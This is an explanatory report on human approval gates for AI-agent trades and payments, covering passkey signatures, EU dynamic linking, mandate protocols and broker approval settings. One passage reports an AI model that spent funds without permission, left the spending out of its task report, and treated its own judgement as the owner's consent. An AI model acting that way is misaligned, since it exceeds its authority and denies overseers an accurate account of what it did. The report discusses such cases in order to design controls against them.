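# Human approval of automated trades and supply-chain actions by cryptographic or biometric confirmation

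## What is a human authorisation gate, and what is it meant to stop?

An authorisation gate is a point at which an automated action cannot proceed until a named person approves it. The action may be a share trade, a payment to a supplier or the dispatch of a container, and a program may have worked out every detail of it. The person approves it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a device that signs the request by adding a code no other device could have produced. Gates are older than artificial intelligence. Many companies have long required a second employee to release a large payment. Gates now have a new use with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions for a user. An agent may choose an action that the user never considered.

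A loss in February 2026 illustrates the problem. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde and given it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers created a token in the bot's name and gave the bot five percent of the supply. On 22 February, an X user asked it for 4 solana, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him every Lobstar token in the wallet. It put the loss at "a quarter million dollars" in a post quoted by ForkLog, while Pash, writing as pashpashpash, put it at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Neither figure is a good guide to what the tokens would have sold for, since CoinDesk, in a report reposted by MEXC, found that the recipient sold them for a profit of $40,000. CoinDesk also noted speculation on X that the episode was a stunt to promote the token, and the explanation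 of the cause comes only from Pash.

By his account, the bot's software had crashed hours earlier and he had restarted it with an empty memory. The bot then read its old conversation logs and resumed its former habits, one of which was to buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send it to people who begged. It did not relearn that the wallet already held a fortune in the token. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance only afterwards, found 52 million tokens and treated all of them as newly bought.

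A message on Pash's phone asking him to confirm the $450,000 transfer would have let him refuse it. A $1,000 cap on any single transfer would also have stopped it, with no person involved.

### How a gate differs from other controls

An automatic limit such as that cap compares an action with a preset number. It is fast and consistent, but it allows everything below that number, including a $300 payment to a scammer. A gate requires approval from a person, who may know things that no rule covers.

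Monitoring after the fact finds an action only once it has taken effect, which is enough if someone can undo it. Nobody could undo the Lobstar Wilde transfer. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists the irreversibility of blockchain transfers among the risks of the case.

Logging in is the control that people most easily confuse with a gate. Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorisation is permission for a particular action. A customer who logs in to a brokerage account has authenticated once, but a program using that session can then place a hundred orders the customer has never seen. A gate must establish who is approving and attach the approval to one identified action. A passkey, which is a private signing key held on the person's device and unlocked by a fingerprint,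 face or PIN, can do both.

Retail trading products already use all of these controls in different combinations. According to a comparison by the personal-finance site Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, Coinbase Advisor needs the user's approval before any action, Coinbase for Agents lets the user cap trade sizes, Robinhood sends a notification for each trade, and Public keeps every action inside one authenticated account. Only Coinbase Advisor's approval requirement is a gate as defined here.

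### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's role in an automated process in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, which is what an authorisation gate requires. A person on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can intervene, for instance with a kill switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, though someone chose the system's settings beforehand and someone may review the results later. The same program can operate in all three ways. For example, a purchasing agent might reorder printer paper with nobody watching but need a manager's approval to buy a new machine. A mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do without asking again, can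 specify which actions need approval.

In practice, "human in the loop" is used more loosely. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, advises firms to consider where to have "human in the loop" oversight of agents, but does not define the phrase. This advice appears in FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. Elsewhere, the chapter lists "human-in-the-loop review" under ongoing monitoring, along with regular checks of a model's outputs for errors or bias. A firm could meet that description by reviewing a sample of last month's transactions. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, also recommended keeping humans in the loop "where appropriate", as paraphrased in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The phrase alone therefore does not show that anyone can stop an action before it happens.

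The difference matters most when events move quickly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and whose decisions are not binding, addressed this in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026). The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and reports its concern that staff may not notice a stray action or be able to intervene quickly. This is a reason not to rely on a person who is merely on the loop. The draft therefore proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds, according to GMA Network.

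CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the intensity of oversight should depend on the materiality and risk of each use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. A trigger therefore need not be a sum of money. The FSB also replaced the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for gate design because a manager who trusts a junior employee with small sums relies on common sense that an agent may not have.

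### The actions, and the path of an order

Five kinds of action recur in this subject, and they differ in how much time they allow and how easily someone can reverse them.

An order to an exchange allows the least time. A trading program first writes an order stating what to buy or sell, how much, and either the worst acceptable price or an instruction to take whatever price the market offers. It sends the order electronically to a broker, since exchanges accept orders only from their members and most traders are not members. The broker's computers check that the account can cover the order and that the order breaks no preset limit, then choose where to send it. A retail customer's order may go to a wholesale dealer instead of an exchange. At an exchange, the trade happens when a program called a matching engine pairs the order with an opposite one at a compatible price. A confirmation then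 travels back along the same path. The money and the shares change hands later, normally on the next business day for US shares.

A gate can hold an order before it leaves the customer's program, or at the broker before the broker forwards it. A gate inside one trading program covers only that program's orders, while one at the broker can cover every order that reaches the account. Neither helps once the order has been matched, because someone who regrets a purchase can usually do no better than sell at the new price.

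A payment is slower in some systems and just as final in others. Card networks have procedures for disputing a charge, but blockchains do not. A purchase order commits a company to buy stated goods at a stated price. Software often issues one when stocks run low, and the buyer can usually withdraw it until the supplier accepts. A change to a supplier's bank details sends every later payment for that supplier to a new account, so one bad approval can lose a company the money for many invoices. A release of goods instructs a warehouse, carrier or port terminal to hand over a shipment. Once a lorry has left with the wrong driver, the remedy is to report it to the police or claim on insurance.

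### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is a mistaken instruction, such as a wrong quantity, a sale entered as a purchase, or a sentence that the software misreads. A gate adds a second check, which is more useful if the screen shows the consequence (the total in dollars, the recipient's name) than if it only repeats the instruction. The check helps little when the person who made the mistake also approves the action and still believes the figure is right. Two-person approval, in which one person prepares an action and another must release it, exists for this reason.

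Finder and the OECD entry both present Lobstar Wilde as a case of misinterpretation, but Pash's analysis points to a software fault. The bot interpreted the request well enough to buy about the right amount, but it did not have a correct record of its own balance. The software had a routine to save important facts when the memory was nearly full, but this did not run because the program had crashed for another reason, a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. A gate has an advantage over that kind of safeguard because it holds the action whatever caused it, so nobody has to foresee the fault.

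The gate has to show the transaction itself, as the wallet or broker will execute it, and not the program's description of it. In the same case, the bot had mistaken the whole balance for a $300 purchase. If it had written the approval request in its own words, Pash might have read that it wanted to send a $300 tip, and agreed.

A system that checks only the log-in cannot tell a customer from a thief using a stolen credential, such as the customer's password, key or logged-in device. A gate helps if approval requires something the thief lacks, such as the owner's phone and fingerprint together. It must also ask the right person. In November 2026 FINRA fined a brokerage firm $4.2 million. According to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026), the regulator alleged among other things that the firm had missed 473 unauthorised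 transfers, which pulled more than $1.5 million into its accounts from customers of other institutions. A gate at that firm would have asked the holder of the receiving account, who may well have been the thief. Only the sending institution could have asked the owner of the money.

In the same case, FINRA alleged that the firm had approved over 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for knowing who the customers were. More than 50 customers had submitted a photograph of a landscape in place of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. A biometric check can show that the person approving an action is the person who enrolled, but whether that person enrolled under a true name depends on what the firm did when it opened the account.

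The last danger, an AI agent acting beyond its authority, is the newest. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA's blog, reports that brokers are moving agents from discussion into early practical use, and he includes among the types that firms are exploring "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and execute transactions. FINRA lists seven risks of agents in general:

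- they may act without human validation and approval;
- they may go beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority;
- their reasoning, which runs through many steps, may be hard to trace or audit;
- they may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data;
- general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge that a specialised task demands;
- badly designed reward functions, the scores by which developers train a system, may steer them towards decisions that harm investors or markets;
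- the known faults of generative AI, including bias and invented facts, remain.

A gate directly addresses the first of these. It also limits the harm from an agent that exceeds its authority, if the agent has to pass through it. It leaves a record of who approved what, which helps an auditor even when the agent's reasoning is unclear. It does not prevent the misuse of data, because an agent can leak a client's file without making any transaction. It supplies missing knowledge only if the person approving has that knowledge.

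Agents have already exceeded their authority over funds, though so far only for small sums. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model spent test tokens of little real-world value without permission, and that OpenAI discovered this only in an audit on 25 September. The model's final report on its task omitted the spending, so a supervisor who relied on that report would not have known about it. OpenAI concluded that the model had judged for itself whether the spending would hurt anyone, and had treated its judgement as the account owner's consent. A human authorisation gate requires the account holder to make that decision instead of the model.

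### Three conditions

A gate that fails any one of three conditions may give little protection against these dangers, however good its cryptography is.

The action must be able to wait. Pash's tip could have waited all day without harming anyone. According to the Finder story on Boston 25 News, the bot's mistake happened in the seconds before anyone could react. That is a sound objection to having a person on the loop, but not to a gate, which holds the action until the person responds. The drawback of a gate is the delay. An hour's wait does no harm to a purchase order for next month's packaging, but an order to buy at a price that will last a fraction of a second is worthless by the time anyone can approve it.

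The person approving a request must also be able to tell a bad one from a good one. Anyone can see that $450,000 is too much for a tip, but a supplier's new account number looks like any other, so the approver needs information that isn't on the screen, for example from a call to someone they already know at the supplier. Trades can be even harder to judge, because an order may make sense only as part of a strategy that an agent assembled in many steps. A supervisor has very little to judge such an order by, which is one reason it is sensible for the FSB to include explainability among the factors that set the level of oversight.

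Finally, the system must have no way to complete the action without approval. OpenAI's model was given neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend, but it spent tokens anyway because it could reach a usable account. Lobstar Wilde did not need to find another route, because Pash had given it direct control of the wallet. Finder notes that he had told the bot to "make no mistakes". He could also have told it to ask him before every transfer, but compliance would then have depended on the same software whose failure caused the loss. The wallet, the broker's system or the bank must enforce the requirement by blocking any transfer that lacks a valid approval.

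## How does a cryptographic or biometric approval work?

A broker's computer that blocks every order without a valid approval must reject both forged approvals and genuine ones that the customer gave for other orders. A digital signature lets it do both. Suppose an AI agent is about to place a limit order, which is an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better. The order is for 500 shares at no more than $40 each, so it can cost at most $20,000.

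### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is a calculation that turns data of any length into a number of limited size, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash. With a good function, nobody can in practice find two different pieces of data with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole order.

A toy hash function multiplies the number of shares by the price, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. For 500 shares at $40, the product is 20,000 and the remainder is 2. For 5,000 shares at the same price, the remainder is 20. This is a bad hash function because 400 shares at $50 also give 2. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes a number of up to 78 digits from every character of the order, and no known method finds two orders that give the same number.

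A signature needs a pair of keys, which are linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone. In a toy version of RSA, an older method that passkeys can still use, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign an order for 500 shares whose hash is 2, the customer's device raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, the broker raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the order's hash. If someone has changed the order to 5,000 shares, its hash is 20, which doesn't match, so the broker rejects it.

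The broker never needed to know the 7. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work it out, but real RSA keys contain a number more than 600 digits long that no existing computer can factor.

### One approval, step by step

Websites and apps use passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn, which the World Wide Web Consortium maintains. The current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). The customer first registers a device, such as a phone. The phone creates a new pair of keys for that broker alone, keeps the private key and sends the public one, which the broker stores with the account. An approval of the share order could then run as follows:

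1. The broker's server writes the order as a record containing the account, the share, the word "buy", the quantity, the price limit, an expiry time and a random number it has never used before. It computes the hash of this record.
2. The server sends the hash to the phone as the challenge, which is the piece of data that the phone must sign.
3. The broker's app displays the order, and the phone asks for a fingerprint or a face scan. The phone itself compares the result with the pattern that its owner enrolled.
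4. If they match, the private key signs the challenge together with the broker's web address and a flag recording that the check succeeded.
5. The server verifies the signature with the stored public key. It checks the address and the flag, computes the hash again from the order it is about to send, and confirms that this equals the challenge. It then forwards the order and marks the challenge as used.

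In an ordinary log-in, the challenge is a random number, 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code. Using the order's hash as the challenge instead turns the log-in into an approval of that one order. Ganesan (2026) uses the same technique in *Agent Authenticator* to have people sign mandates, and points out that it works on existing passkey devices without changes.

Suppose someone changes 500 to 5,000 in the order after the customer has approved it, raising the possible cost to $200,000. When the server hashes the altered order at the last step, the result does not match the hash the customer signed. Replacing the old hash in the signed message with the new one does not help, because the signature then no longer fits the message. Making a new signature would require the phone and another successful check on it.

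Without the random number in the record, two identical orders would have the same hash, and a copy of the first approval could release the second order. A hash function treats "40" and "40.00" as different data, so the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for purchases by AI agents, requires software to put data into one standard form.

Passkeys protect against imitation sites because the phone uses each one only for the site that registered it, and the browser supplies the site's address. A customer who mistakes a fake broker's page for the real one therefore cannot sign an order there with the real broker's passkey.

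### Who touched the device, and where the fingerprint goes

WebAuthn distinguishes two checks that can look alike to the user. A test of user presence establishes only that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. User verification requires a PIN, password, fingerprint or face, and is meant to tell one person from another. A colleague who picks up someone else's security key can pass the presence test but should fail user verification.

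A gate needs user verification, but the default setting in WebAuthn is "preferred", under which the device verifies the user only if it can. The broker therefore has to require verification and reject any response that lacks the verification flag.

Even when the device verifies the user, the broker does not learn who the person is. According to W3C, repeated verification shows that the same user acted each time, but "the same user" may be several people. Some phones let a whole family enrol fingerprints, and anyone who knows the PIN can usually unlock the key. This weakens two-person approval in particular. If two employees can unlock each other's devices, one of them can both prepare and release a payment.

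The fingerprint normally stays on the phone because the broker does not need it. WebAuthn requires the device to verify the user and use the private key inside the same protected boundary, so the broker receives only a signed flag indicating that the user was verified. A thief who copies the broker's database gets public keys, which cannot be used to sign anything. The database contains no fingerprints, which matters because customers could not replace stolen ones. The phone's check can still accept the wrong finger or reject the right one.

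The private key, however, may not stay on one device. Many consumer passkeys are "multi-device" credentials, which a cloud service can copy to the owner's other devices so that losing a phone does not lock the owner out. An approval with such a key shows that one of those devices signed, but not which. A firm that wants to tie approvals to one piece of hardware can require a single-device passkey, for example on a security key that it posts to the employee. A flag in the signed data shows whether a passkey is single-device or multi-device. Ganesan recommends single-device passkeys for people who approve agents' actions.

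### The text on the screen

The steps described so far protect an order only after the customer has approved it. If the agent requests 5,000 shares from the start, the server hashes an order for 5,000, the customer's fingerprint authorizes a signature on it, and every check succeeds. The customer can notice a wrong quantity only by reading the order on the screen.

The broker's app has to show the order because the phone's own prompt won't. In the log-in that W3C describes, the device shows the user's account and some information about the site making the request. The challenge sent to the phone is only a hash of the order, so the phone cannot display "buy 5,000 shares".

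The app must build the text that the customer approves from the record that the server hashed, because an agent's own description can repeat its mistake, as the Lobstar Wilde bot's would have. If the app shows the agent's description, the customer may read "buying 500 shares, as you asked" and sign an order for 5,000. An ordinary program can copy the quantity from the record onto the screen and multiply it by the price limit, so the customer sees $200,000 instead of the $20,000 he expected.

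Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, makes this a requirement. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the approval screen the "Trusted Surface" and forbids its operator to use a language model for any processing or communication. None of AP2's other four roles has this restriction. Merchants, payment processors and providers of card credentials may use language models to communicate, but must use ordinary code for verification.

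### Dynamic linking in European payments

European law already requires something similar for online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know, something they possess, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A passkey on a phone can supply two at once, possession of the phone and a fingerprint. This evidence generates an authentication code, which the bank or other payment provider may accept only once.

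Article 5 of the regulation adds dynamic linking, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee. The provider must make the payer aware of both. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only for the original amount and payee. Any change to either makes the code invalid. Article 5 also requires providers to protect the information displayed to the payer at every stage. The share order illustrates why this duty matters as much as the code.

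The regulation applies to payment providers, so it can cover an online transfer of money to a broker but not the order placed with that money. Tying the approval to the amount and payee would also not be enough for a share order, because buying 500 shares at $40 and buying 400 at $50 cost the same and go through the same broker. A broker that wanted equivalent protection would have to tie the approval to the share, the direction of the trade, the quantity and the price limit.

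Dynamic linking does not have to use a signature. A recital to the regulation (European Commission, 2018) lists both one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable solutions. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds that the payer's device need not compute the code, so a bank can comply by computing it on its own servers. This protects the customer against a changed amount as long as the bank's systems work properly, but in a dispute the proof depends on the bank's own records, whereas with a passkey it depends on a key that the bank never held.

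The rule is also less strict for batches of payments. The code must be specific to the batch's total and to the named payees, but the text does not mention how much each payee receives. A company that pays forty suppliers in one batch would be wise to have its software hash the whole list, including each amount.

The regulation lets providers skip the procedure in several cases, some of which resemble mandates. Under Article 13, a payer who has approved a list of trusted payees may pay anyone on it without a new approval, and the article sets no limit on the amount. A payer who has approved a series of equal payments to one payee need not approve the later ones. Providers may also allow online payments of up to €30 without approval, until either the running total since the last approval passes €100 or the payer has made five in a row. In the first two cases, the important approval comes when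 the payer adds a name to the list or starts the series.

### Mandates: signing limits in advance

A limit order is a simple mandate. The customer sets a maximum price, such as $40, and the market determines the exact price and time of the trade. Mandates for AI agents can also cover choices beyond price, such as what to buy or which seller to use. Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are both schemes for recording what a person has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards.

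AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each contains a hash of the basket that the merchant has signed, so nobody can use the payment approval for one basket to buy another.

When the user is present, AP2 works as a full authorisation gate. The agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. The Trusted Surface shows the user the contents and the price, prompts for a fingerprint or similar check, and signs both mandates. The payment companies and the merchant then verify the mandates before the sale goes through.

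A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of specifying a finished basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits. A payment mandate can restrict the amount of each payment, the total budget, the payees, the cards or accounts, the dates, and how often and how many times the agent may pay (for example, monthly and at most twelve times). A checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and the items. One example requires one pair of shoes, in either the red or the blue style, and one pair of socks. A basket with both styles of shoe fails the check, as does one without socks.

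The agent then shops alone. When it has a basket that meets the limits, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key. The merchant checks the goods against the limits, and the payment companies check the payment. In the documentation's sample data, an open mandate for a limited-edition trainer is valid for one hour, and the agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds after the mandate is created.

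AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, so that the agent cannot use one permission to buy two things.

The user may have to act again in several cases. If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether a basket meets the limits, it can return an error, and the user must then approve that particular basket. A merchant can also require confirmation when the request is too vague, for instance because it doesn't identify a specific product. The bank that issued the card can require its own check. Anything outside the limits needs a new mandate.

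Mandates work best when a computer can check the limits. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Any payment company can check the price, but "near the main stage" is not among the listed kinds of limit, so the agent would have to translate it into a list of acceptable tickets. If the user reads and approves that list, the mandate contains their decision about what counts as near, whereas a mandate that gives only the price leaves that decision to the agent.

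AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign mandates with its own key on the user's behalf, and the sample mandate for the trainers names such a key. This signature is weaker evidence than one made with a key on the user's phone, because it proves only that the company reported an approval. The same company may run both the agent and the Trusted Surface, provided that no language model operates the screen. That restriction protects users against the agent's errors, but they still have to trust the company.

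### Agent Authenticator

A merchant that receives an order from an agent may want to know whether a person looked at that purchase or only set the limits beforehand. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has a design that records this in every request. It is meant for coding agents, which write and publish software, but the same record would be useful to a broker.

In his design, the agent never holds a key. A separate program called the authenticator, which runs on the same machine or in the cloud, keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. A person first uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. For each request, the authenticator checks the mandate and adds two flags. The "mb" flag means that the action falls within the mandate, and the "ha" flag means that a human approved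 that specific action.

A routine action needs only the first flag. For an action on the mandate's list of exceptions, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person signs a hash of that one request. The request then includes the signature, so the service can verify it instead of trusting the flag. A broker could accept orders below $1,000 on the mandate alone and require the second flag above that. An investigator could later tell which of two hundred trades the customer had approved individually.

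The authenticator also keeps a log of what it signed and refused. Each entry contains a hash that links it to the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. An administrator could switch the authenticator off, but the interruption would be visible.

Ganesan has not built the full system, and he reports no measurements of speed, security or ease of use. His evidence is an informal analysis and a table of five past incidents involving stolen or misused credentials. He judges that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. He chose the incidents and estimated the outcomes himself, so the table is better read as an explanation of the design than as a test. The analysis also excludes attackers with administrator control of a developer's machine. That is a large omission for desktop computers, because he notes that most of them cannot prove which program asked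 for a signature. He leaves open whether people would read the approval requests carefully.

### BIND: using the face as the key

With a passkey, a face scan unlocks a key, which then signs the approval. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes combining the face directly with the agent's permission. The proposed system, BIND, is meant to prove that a particular person, rather than someone else with that person's phone, gave a particular agent a particular task.

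Two photographs of one face never produce exactly the same data, so their hashes would not match. BIND therefore uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. A very simple code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value.

Suppose the agent's permission is the single bit 1, which this code turns into 111. The user's camera reduces their face to the bits 011. BIND compares the two strings position by position and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 100. The agent carries this result, called the delegation token. Later, an identity provider that holds an earlier scan of the same face, 010, combines that scan with the token the same way and gets 110. The majority is 1, so the provider recovers the permission even though the two scans differ in one place. A stranger's face, 101, would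 give 001, whose majority is the wrong bit, 0. A separate hash of the permission exposes the error.

In the real system, the permission is 1,024 bits long, and the code expands it to 3,072. The code can recover the permission if up to about 14% of the expanded bits differ, or roughly 430. The permission contains the agent's encrypted identity and task scope. Once the identity provider has recovered the permission, a second service decrypts it and issues the agent's credentials. The provider and the service both keep records, so an auditor can trace an action to the agent and from there to the person.

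The team tested the matching on three standard collections of face photographs, with three face-recognition models and tokens of different lengths. The headline result is a true match rate of 96% with no false matches. It comes from one model with the shortest token, on a collection of frontal photographs called CFP-FF. The same setting did less well elsewhere:

| Photo collection | True matches | False matches |
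|---|---|---|
| CFP-FF | 96.00% | 0.00% |
| LFW-a | 93.27% | 0.12% |
| Multi-PIE | 89.16% | 0.00% |

At a rate of 96%, the system would turn away the right person about once in 25 attempts. Longer permissions made this worse, and with 4,096 bits the same model matched only 84.8% on CFP-FF. The true false match rate may also be higher than the zero reported. All the CFP-FF percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each type, and finding no false match in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%.

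Benjamin and colleagues made their test harder in one way, by assuming that an attacker had already stolen the user's secret settings for converting a face into bits. But they used existing photographs and did not test live users, working agents, or attempts to fool the camera with a picture or a mask. They leave a rigorous security analysis to future work.

BIND also gives up an advantage of passkeys, which is that the server holds only a public key and cannot produce the customer's signature. BIND's identity provider stores the converted face data unencrypted, although the team says other techniques could protect it. This creates a privacy risk. It also weakens the claim that a user could not deny having given a permission, because the provider has what it needs to make a token that passes its own check. If the user and the provider disagreed about who had created a token, the token alone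 could not settle the dispute.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a customer disputes a purchase of 5,000 shares, and the broker produces a valid passkey signature on that order. The signature proves that the private key registered to the account was used to sign that exact data, so the customer cannot plausibly claim that the broker changed the quantity afterwards. If the verification flag is set, someone also passed the check on the device.

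The customer can still say that a relative who knew the PIN approved the order, or that the screen showed 500. AP2's specification treats a verified set of mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but this holds only if the approval screen worked correctly. The signature covers the data sent for signing, not the image on the display. To answer the claim about the screen, the broker would need separate evidence about its app, such as the version in use that day and a record of how that version displays an order.

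He can instead admit that the screen showed 5,000 but say that he did not take it in. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes "reading and understanding prompts", and describes the touch or fingerprint as a step often used to indicate consent. The device can record the fingerprint, but it cannot measure whether he understood the prompt. The calculation also does not depend on whether $40 was a sensible price for the shares.

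## Which brokers and regulators require approval for orders placed by AI agents?

Interactive Brokers and Scalable Capital let customers connect an AI agent to their accounts, and both require the customer to approve every order the agent prepares. Robinhood asks for approval by default when customers use the agents in its own app, but customers can turn this setting off. The brokers chose these arrangements themselves. Under FINRA's advice and the FSB's guidance, firms decide which actions need a person's approval.

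All three brokers connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, originally from Anthropic, that lets AI applications use outside services. The broker offers a list of tools, such as one that fetches a share price and one that places an order, and the agent calls the ones it needs. A broker can restrict an agent by leaving a tool off the list or attaching a condition to its use.

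### Brokers that ask every time

At Interactive Brokers, the agent drafts an "instruction", for example to buy 50 Apple shares at 2% below the current price. The draft appears in a tab of the broker's own software, where the customer can edit, submit or ignore it. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, instructions "never become orders automatically". The agent cannot complete a trade through this connection, so the approval requirement does not depend on the agent following rules.

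Interactive Brokers leaves all the checking to the customer, who is responsible for reviewing each draft order. It warns that drafts may be inaccurate or may not reflect what the customer wants. One request can produce many drafts. For example, the company suggests asking an agent to halve every holding whose price has recently swung sharply, which could leave a customer with fifteen such holdings to review fifteen drafts.

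Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 25 August 2026. Agents can prepare trades and savings plans but cannot deposit or withdraw money. Customers must approve each trade or plan before it is executed (Scalable Capital, 2026). A savings plan invests a fixed sum at regular intervals, so one approval covers many later purchases.

Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* offers three levels of access (read only, restricted and full) but does not explain whether full access changes the approval step. The bank did tell Fortune that users must approve trades before execution (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). The bank also suggests asking an agent to change the price limit on an existing order, but does not say whether the customer must approve the new limit. Raising the limit on a purchase,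 at least, should require new approval, because a customer who agreed to pay €200 a share has not agreed to pay €230.

### What changed at Robinhood between May and September 2026

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May. In the launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders for the customer "when appropriate", but did not define when that was. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported that agents could trade without approval of each transaction. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents the same day and let customers choose to approve every purchase, but it announced no such setting for share orders.

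Customers could still tell their agent to ask first. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed separate tools for simulating and placing an order. The company warned, including in its *Agentic Trading overview*, that an agent told to act without asking could trade without the customer's confirmation. Whether an order waited for a person depended on what the customer had told the agent and whether the agent complied. This safeguard is weak because an agent can lose an instruction the same way the Lobstar Wilde bot lost track of its balance.

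By July, Robinhood was building an approval setting for trades placed by an AI agent in its app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees testing the agent, calls the setting Trade Approvals. When it is on, the agent presents each trade for confirmation before submitting it; otherwise, the agent may submit trades without further review. The employees were trading with their own money, and Robinhood told them not to rely on the setting because it was unfinished.

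Robinhood announced the in-app agents on 29 September. Customers see the approval setting when they create an agent, and Robinhood (2026) states that it "defaults to on" and that customers can change it at any time. Fortune's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a launch to millions of users with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Robinhood's announcement described the agents as "coming soon".

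The default does not reliably cover outside agents. In a product review updated in November, Finder reports that Robinhood was still extending approvals to accounts connected through MCP and that some customers did not have them. Those customers could only ask the agent to show them the order first. Approval is arguably more important for outside agents, because Robinhood neither selects nor operates them.

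Customers can also disconnect an agent with one tap, but this does less than a kill switch. Under the testers' terms, pausing the agent or turning approvals back on stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. Customers have to cancel those separately before they are filled.

| Product | What the customer approves | How | Can the customer switch approval off? | Other limits | Who bears a loss |
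|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Every order | Reviews and submits a draft in the broker's software | No | Customer chooses which data the agent can read | Customer |
| Scalable Capital | Every trade and savings plan | Approves in the Scalable app | The bank describes no way to do so | No deposits or withdrawals by agents | Customer |
| Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* (agents in the app) | Every trade, by default | Reviews and confirms in the app | Yes | Agent trades only the money in a separate account | Customer |
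| Robinhood, outside agents | Every trade, if the customer has the setting and uses it | Reviews and confirms, or tells the agent to ask | Yes | Same separate account, but the agent can read data from all the customer's accounts | Customer |
| Robinhood, agent credit card | Every purchase, if the customer chooses | Approves before the purchase goes through | Yes | Separate virtual card with a spending limit | Customer |

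The last column is the same in every row, so a customer who approves every order gets no extra compensation. If the agent buys the wrong share, the customer bears the loss whether they confirmed the order or had switched approval off. Robinhood offers to have its support staff compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which may help settle a dispute.

Other companies ask the customer to approve a plan instead of each trade. In an article on the regulatory debate, Finder reports that Public requires approval before an agent goes live, and that SoFi's Composer follows rules the customer sets and can first test on past prices. Coinbase compares the caps in Coinbase for Agents to handing over a gift card. Kraken has promised a "human in the loop" in its next app, but that phrase does not commit it to any of these designs.

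### Most approvals appear to be a tap

The three brokers describe stronger checks for connecting an agent than for placing each order. None describes a fingerprint, passkey signature or other second factor for individual orders. Scalable Capital requires a log-in and two-factor authentication at the start and again at regular intervals. Its product chief, Alexander Seipp, told Hong that the agent connection uses the same security as the bank's existing apps, including strong customer authentication. At Interactive Brokers, the customer logs in on the broker's own screen, so the AI company never receives the password.

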